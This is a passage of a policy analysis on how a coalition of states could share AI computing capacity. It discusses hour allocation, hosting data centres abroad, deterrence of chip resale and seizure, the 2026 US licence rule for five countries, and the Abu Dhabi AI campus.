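The three states' alternatives add up to 10,000 chips, so buying together yields 2,000 more. The coalition can divide those 2,000 however it likes without giving any state a reason to leave. If Cora got all of them, it would have 3,000 chips, and the other two would still have as many as they could get alone. A coalition that wants to help its poorer members should therefore first work out how many extra chips it gains by buying together, because that is the most it can safely give away. If it requires richer members to share more than this to be admitted, they will join only out of goodwill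 or for some benefit other than chips.

EuroHPC comes close to this arrangement. Host states are guaranteed capacity in return for their own money, and reviewers allocate most of the capacity the Union has paid for. Only those who help pay for buying and running the machines may vote on those matters.

Allocating capacity by merit gives it to people who can use it well, but winning often depends on experience. A university that has already run large jobs can write a better application than one that has not, so early winners tend to keep winning. Companies may also choose not to apply if they have to show reviewers their plans or publish their results. In a security coalition, members would have to agree on what counts as merit, and one state may object to a military project that another values.

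Allocating hours by price requires no reviewers and discourages people from asking for hours they don't need. Its main fault is that a rich firm can outbid a public laboratory whose work is worth more to society. A coalition could reduce this problem by giving each member a share and letting members sell hours to one another. If Cora could use only 1,000 of its 3,000 chips, it could rent the rest to Ana and spend the money on something else. Buyers would have to pass the same checks as any other customer, or outsiders could get access through resale.

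Members also have to decide when each gets its hours. Five members with equal shares of a 1,000-chip cluster could have 200 chips each all year, or take turns with all 1,000 for 73 days. Either way, each gets about 1.75 million chip-hours. A steady 200 chips suits a member that runs a service for the public, while a turn with the whole cluster suits one that wants to train a large model. But the member with the last turn waits 292 days, while its rivals' models improve and the chips grow older. It also has to trust the others to honour the arrangement after their own turns. That member could reasonably ask for extra hours, or for a small steady allocation while it waits.

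## Placing data centres in member states

Members that share a cluster have to trust the host state most of all, because its police could seize the machines. A coalition still has reasons to place data centres in several member states. New hosts provide land and electricity, and a state with its own data centre may have more to lose by breaking the rules. But hosting one could also make the state less dependent on the coalition. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the data centre the host controls.

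### Territory, operator and supplier

A government's power over a data centre can come from the centre's location, its operator or its chip supplier. In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu examine how much AI compute a country has on its territory, and which countries the data centres' owners and chip vendors come from. For a coalition, the operator matters more than the owner because the operator decides who may log in.

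| Source of control | Who has it | What they can do | What they can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | The host state | Inspect the site, cut its power, seize the machines | Obtain new chips |
| Operator | The company that runs the site and, through it, the company's home state | Admit or refuse customers, keep records of use | Stop the host from seizing the machines |
| Supplier | The chip designer and the states whose export law covers its chips | Withhold future chips | Take back chips already delivered |

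These powers often belong to different states. A data centre in Johor, Malaysia, may have an American operator and use chips made in Taiwan to an American design. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its own companies abroad, so Malaysia and the United States could both give that operator orders. If the United States demanded customer records that Malaysian law protected, the operator would have to break one country's law or the other's.

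### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how often a foreign company runs a country's data centres. In 2024 they used an AI search tool to look for "sovereign compute projects" in 193 countries, followed up with ordinary searches, and checked every entry by hand. They found 775 existing or planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded investment of $360 billion. Chip counts are rarely published, so they used investment as a rough measure of computing power.

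| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| The host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies are known to run fewer than a fifth of the projects but about half by value, because their projects are much larger. Their true share by value could be between 48 and 84 per cent, depending on who runs the projects with no known operator. If those projects resemble the rest, it is about 75 per cent.

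Richardson and colleagues then combine their 48 per cent result with an estimate that 54 per cent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. Adding 48 per cent of the remaining 46 gives 76 per cent of global capacity over which the US government might claim authority, either because the data centres are on its territory or because of who operates them. That total is less reliable than it looks, because the 54 per cent comes from a count of the largest cloud companies' data centres, while the 48 per cent comes from a sample that includes planned sites and covers China poorly. The study's starting list of operators also includes Equinix, which mainly rents out space and power to companies that bring their own machines, and in that role doesn't decide who may log in.

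Building a data centre at home seldom gives a country all three kinds of control. Confirmed domestic operators account for only 11 per cent of the investment the study covered, and every AI project whose chips the team could identify used American designs. The study ended before most of the large deals in Malaysia and the Gulf, so it is a better guide to the general pattern than to the situation in 2026.

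### Which countries have cloud regions for AI

In *Compute North vs. Compute South*, the Oxford researchers Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins listed the cloud regions (groups of linked data centres) of six large American and Chinese providers in October 2023 and recorded which NVIDIA chips customers could rent in each. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, of which 101 regions in 30 countries offered at least one of the chips they looked for. Only nine regions offered the H100, eight of them in the United States and one in the Netherlands.

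"Compute North vs. Compute South" groups countries by the AI cloud hardware they host. Countries in the "Compute North" have chips suited to training models, those in the "Compute South" have older chips better suited to running them, and those in the "Compute Desert" have neither. Most of the countries discussed later in this section were in the Compute South or had almost no such hardware.

| Country, October 2023 | Cloud regions | Regions with the chips counted | Most advanced of those chips |
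|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 6 | 5 | A100 (2020) |
| Indonesia | 5 | 2 | V100 (2017) |
| Thailand | 3 | 2 | V100 |
| Brazil | 5 | 1 | V100 |
| Malaysia | 1 | 1 | V100 |
| United Arab Emirates | 3 | 0 | None |

Less than three years later, ByteDance and Aolani were planning to install 36,000 B200s in Malaysia. A repeat of the census would have missed them, because Aolani isn't one of the six providers it covers. The census also doesn't count the chips in each region. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) likewise warns against treating a general cloud region as a large AI cluster.

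A later Oxford census added three European providers. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, the census found AI chips in 132 of 225 regions, across 33 countries, and hardware for training in 24 of them. Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI regions run by their own companies. Counting small local providers would add some countries to that list, but most states that might join a coalition would need a foreign company to run a large AI data centre for them, at least at first.

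### What a new host adds

Chips need a powered building to run in, and Microsoft was short of such buildings in 2025. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) argues that AI capacity is now often limited by whether a site can support the chips, since grid connections, cooling and permits take much longer to arrange than the chips do. A member with spare electricity could therefore add capacity even if it had no AI industry.

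This argument is sound, but promised sites may be delayed or never built. Richardson and colleagues found reports of delays, cancellations or other serious setbacks in 12 per cent of projects, and in 30 per cent of those in Malaysia. Small sites spread across many countries are also more useful for running models than for training them.

The political argument for placing data centres in member states is that the hosts will have something to lose. Malaysia's stake is smaller than the nearly $100 billion invested in its data centres, because investors would bear much of the loss if the projects failed. The state would lose taxes, jobs and local computing.

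An expelled host would keep the building, the power connection and the trained staff, and could look for other chips to install. Hosting therefore strengthens the coalition's hold on a member only if it adds more to the value of membership than to what the member could keep or replace after leaving. Suppose membership is worth 100 a year to a state that rents from abroad, and the state could replace 20 of that by itself. It would lose 80 a year by leaving. If hosting a data centre raises the value of membership to 130 but lets the state replace 60, it would lose only 70.

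### The host's choice

A host can also make money by secretly serving outsiders. Suppose membership brings it 100 a year, and a secret deal would pay 300 once. Suppose too that the host values a benefit next year at 0.9 of the same benefit today (economists call this 0.9 the discount factor). If the coalition finds out and expels it, the host loses, in today's terms, 90 next year, 81 the year after and so on, which adds up to 100 × 0.9/(1 − 0.9), or 900.

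The host stays loyal if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain. If *q* is the chance of detection and expulsion, this means 900*q* ≥ 300, so *q* must be at least one third. This threshold is the same if the host can make such a deal every year until the coalition catches it.

If the host could replace 60 of the 100 by itself, it would lose only 40 a year if expelled, or 360 in total. The coalition would then have to catch and expel it at least 83 per cent of the time.

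| Situation | Value of what the host would lose | Chance of detection and expulsion needed |
|---|---|---|
| No substitute | 900 | 33% |
| Could replace 30 a year | 630 | 48% |
| Could replace 60 a year | 360 | 83% |
| Could replace 70 a year | 270 | Even certainty is not enough |
| No substitute, but a 10% yearly risk of losing access anyway | 426 | 70% |
| No substitute, and suspension for three years instead of expulsion | 244 | Even certainty is not enough |

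The last two rows complicate advice given earlier. A member that fears being cut off for unrelated reasons is more tempted to cheat because it has less to lose, which gives the coalition another reason to make access secure. Suspension is a more credible threat than expulsion, but a three-year suspension would not deter a host from taking a deal this large.

Expelling a host also harms the other members. Suppose the coalition's data centres can finish 100 jobs a day and receive 75. By the formula for queues, a job takes 58 minutes on average. If a host that provides capacity for 20 jobs a day and sends five of the 75 leaves with its machines, the average rises to 2.4 hours. A host with a large share of the machines may reasonably doubt that the others would expel it. A coalition could make the threat more believable by keeping some capacity in reserve and limiting how much it places in any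 one state.

### Possession, resale and independence

AKmember state that hosts a data centre could seize the machines. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments with the American and British oil companies that held exclusive rights to land in the Middle East before producing states nationalised the industry. The paper uses the comparison mainly to warn governments about depending on foreign companies, but it also illustrates the risk of seizure for anyone who builds data centres in another country.

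The comparison is weaker for data centres because a seized cluster gets no new chips, whereas a nationalised oil field goes on producing oil. If the cluster's output loses 30 per cent of its value each year as better chips appear elsewhere, everything it will ever produce is worth 2.7 times its first year's output at the same discount factor. A loyal host that receives a steady share of an up-to-date cluster gets ten times its yearly share. The host therefore gains from seizure only if it would otherwise receive less than 27 per cent of the value. This assumes that the host can run the machines without the operator and suffers no other penalty, so the real threshold is probably lower. A coalition can protect itself by giving hosts a generous share, as EuroHPC does.

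Resale is a more likely problem because the host or a local company can do it quietly, and the risk depends more on the operator's loyalty than on the data centre's location. One way is to ship the chips elsewhere. Ang (2026), in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, relays a report that Indonesian officials inspected a Megaspeed subsidiary's premises and found server racks without GPUs. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and empty racks don't show where the chips went. An honest operator would notice within minutes if thousands of chips dropped off its network, so this kind of diversion usually needs the operator's help. The other way is to leave the chips in place and rent them to outsiders, which also depends on the operator.

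Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign" products of companies such as NVIDIA, Microsoft and OpenAI give governments more control over infrastructure and data, but often rearrange their dependence on foreign suppliers without reducing it. A host can learn to run a data centre in a few years, but it can't make advanced chips, and the main rival supplier, Huawei, has few to spare. For now, most hosts are closer to the top row of the table than to the row where they could replace 60 a year. That could change if Chinese chips became plentiful, because a host with buildings, power and trained staff could switch faster than a state starting from nothing.

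### Licences for five countries

The November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for transfers within each country, even when the customer has no link to China. The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS will decide each application on its merits, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026).

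The exception for American companies relies on control over the operator instead of trust in the host country. This makes sense for detection, since the US government can demand records from an American parent company and punish it at home. But American operators may still rent to Chinese customers. One of the largest clusters in ChinaTalk's estimate of Chinese rentals was Oracle's in Johor. Only § 744.24 deals with rentals of that kind.

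The rule threatens import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion, which would add to a disloyal host's losses. If the restrictions cost the host another 50 a year, its loss rises from 900 to 1,350, and a 22 per cent chance of being caught is enough to keep it loyal. For the host that could replace 60 of the 100, the loss rises from 360 to 810, and the chance of being caught needed to keep it loyal falls from 83 per cent to 37. A trade penalty is most useful against hosts that the loss of compute alone wouldn't deter, because substitute chips don't replace lost exports.

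The rule sets out what the five countries would lose by tolerating evasion, but does not guarantee them chips if they behave well. Singapore seems to want to change this. Its government said it did not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round other countries' laws, according to Ang. Xinhua's *Singapore studies impact of new U.S. chip export controls* (2026) reports that two ministries were talking to affected companies and US officials about the scope of the controls. They were also looking for ways to secure "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, as EconoTimes reports. By 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on arrangements for this access, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026).

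Malaysia had begun to respond before the rule came out. Since July 2025 it has required permits for high-performance American AI chips that leave or pass through the country. According to AsiaOne's *MITI says it never cleared Megaspeed, Speedmatrix* (2026), the trade ministry said on 13 November that it had never cleared Megaspeed or its Malaysian affiliate, Speedmatrix. The ministry also said it was working with customs officials to find out whether chips the companies had imported had since left the country.

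These measures deal with chips that move, so they would not affect Chinese firms that rent chips in Johor. Malaysia stands to lose that rental business under § 744.24. The Star's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington to clarify what the rule meant for data-centre services to third parties. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that he also said Malaysia would notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements. On the same day CNA reported the government's position that data centres must comply.

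Thailand's vice-minister for commerce, Kirida Bhaopichitr, also promised to scrutinise data centres more closely and said the country did not want to become a hub for sending American goods on to China, according to Ang. Indonesia said it was reviewing the rule and consulting its industry.

The replies fit the prediction that a host with much to lose and no good substitute will cooperate, but statements made within days of a threat are weak evidence. Malaysia's permits are better evidence because they came more than a year earlier and burden its own traders.

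The pressure could also backfire by making membership less valuable. By 13 November, three days before BIS announced the rule, about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled, according to banking executives cited in Teoh (2026), *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling*. If Malaysia loses investment however well it behaves, its government has less reason to turn down Chinese tenants or, later, Chinese chips.

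### The campus in Abu Dhabi

The largest test of hosting is in the United Arab Emirates. In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the launch of a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the Emirati AI company G42 leads a consortium with American partners under a framework agreed by the two governments.

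Five gigawatts could run about 3.6 million H100s, assuming each needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling. ChinaTalk's estimate for all of China in April 2026 was 2.8 million. An American-led coalition would want to be very sure it could trust a host with that much computing power.

The consortium divides control between the two countries. The territory is Emirati, the chips are American, and companies from both countries help build and run the site. The strongest safeguard so far has been US control over the supply of chips. ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Washington approved large purchases in July 2026, after the Emirates had helped the United States in its war with Iran. By then, the host had waited 14 months from the launch and made sacrifices to show its loyalty. This leverage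 will shrink once most of the chips are in place, but the need to replace old ones should preserve some of it.

It is unclear how many chips have reached the campus. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) reports that Aleria, an Abu Dhabi company, has deployed 16,000 NVIDIA chips. However, Aleria's expansion includes a data centre in the United States, and there is no sign that the chips belong to the campus. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reported in late October that the first 200 megawatts should begin operating before the end of the year. That is 4 per cent of the planned capacity, enough to power about 140,000 H100s.

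G42's chief executive also presented AI services as a possible export business. Export income would help the coalition by giving the Emirates more to lose, but an exporter wants as many customers as possible, including some that other members would refuse. Section 744.24 covers large rentals to Chinese firms, but many other disputes over customers would fall outside it.

### Attacks on Gulf data centres

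A data centre abroad may also be easier for an enemy to hit. In March 2026 Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. The fighting damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the Emirates, and their services were still disrupted in September, according to *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). In April Iran's armed forces named Stargate, the campus's 1-gigawatt cluster, as a target in a video that showed it on a map beside an air base that American aircraft use.

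The damage in March could have been incidental to attacks on other targets, but the video made the threat to AI data centres explicit. The Emirates apparently received chips because it helped in the war, but its alliance with the United States also makes those chips a target.

Stan relays a Reuters report, citing six unnamed people, that planners are replacing the single ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites across the country. They are considering underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences. Reuters could not establish whether anyone had approved the new plan or what it would cost.

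Other reports suggest that plans have changed little. The Saudi newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah (2026) reported in September that state-backed companies had continued work on the campus after taking measures to protect their staff at the height of the war. In October NVIDIA said its plans in the region had not changed (Combs, 2026, *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*). NVIDIA has a commercial interest in selling chips, so its statement isn't strong evidence. But the accounts are compatible if the total capacity stays the same and only the layout changes.

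Spreading data centres across member states would protect against losing all capacity at once, but would not necessarily reduce the average loss. Suppose any site has a 5 per cent chance each year of being knocked out. If all capacity is on one campus, there is a 5 per cent chance of losing everything. With ten equal sites whose risks are independent, the chance of losing all ten is negligible. The average loss is still 5 per cent of capacity, however, and the chance of losing at least one site rises to 40 per cent. In a war the risks would not be independent, since one attack could hit several sites.

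Splitting a campus across several sites would work if it mainly runs finished models, but not if it is built for very large training runs. A coalition that can choose between host countries should put its largest training clusters where an attack is least likely, and keep spare capacity elsewhere for members whose services depend on an exposed site.

### Which arrangements favour the club

In each arrangement below, the data centre stands in a member state.

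| Operator | Source of chips | The coalition's hold on the host |
|---|---|---|
| A company from another member | The coalition | Strong: the operator can refuse outsiders, and a disloyal host gets no new chips |
| The host's own company | The coalition | Moderate: it depends on inspections and on future chips |
| A company from an excluded country | The coalition | Weak: only the supply of future chips restrains the operator |
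| The host's own company | A rival supplier | Very weak: the coalition has little left to withhold |

A secret deal is more likely to be detected if the operator comes from another member state, and a host that depends on the coalition's chips loses more if it is expelled. The host also needs a large enough share of the computing to prefer staying a member to seizing the data centre. Abu Dhabi falls between the first two rows, depending on whether G42 or its American partners decide who may log in. Projects in India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa may belong in the second row. Richardson and colleagues found more than $10 billion of investment there with no identifiable American or Chinese operator, so a coalition might have to rely mainly on chips and on agreements with those governments.

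The first arrangement can still fail if the operators and the chips come from the same state. The host would then depend on that state for both, and would have a strong reason to look for another supplier. An operator from a third member would spread control more widely. For example, a Japanese company could run a site in Johor with American chips, so that no single government would control the site, the operator and the chips. The current US rule discourages this by exempting only American companies from the licence. A coalition could extend the exemption to companies from every member state that screens its customers properly.
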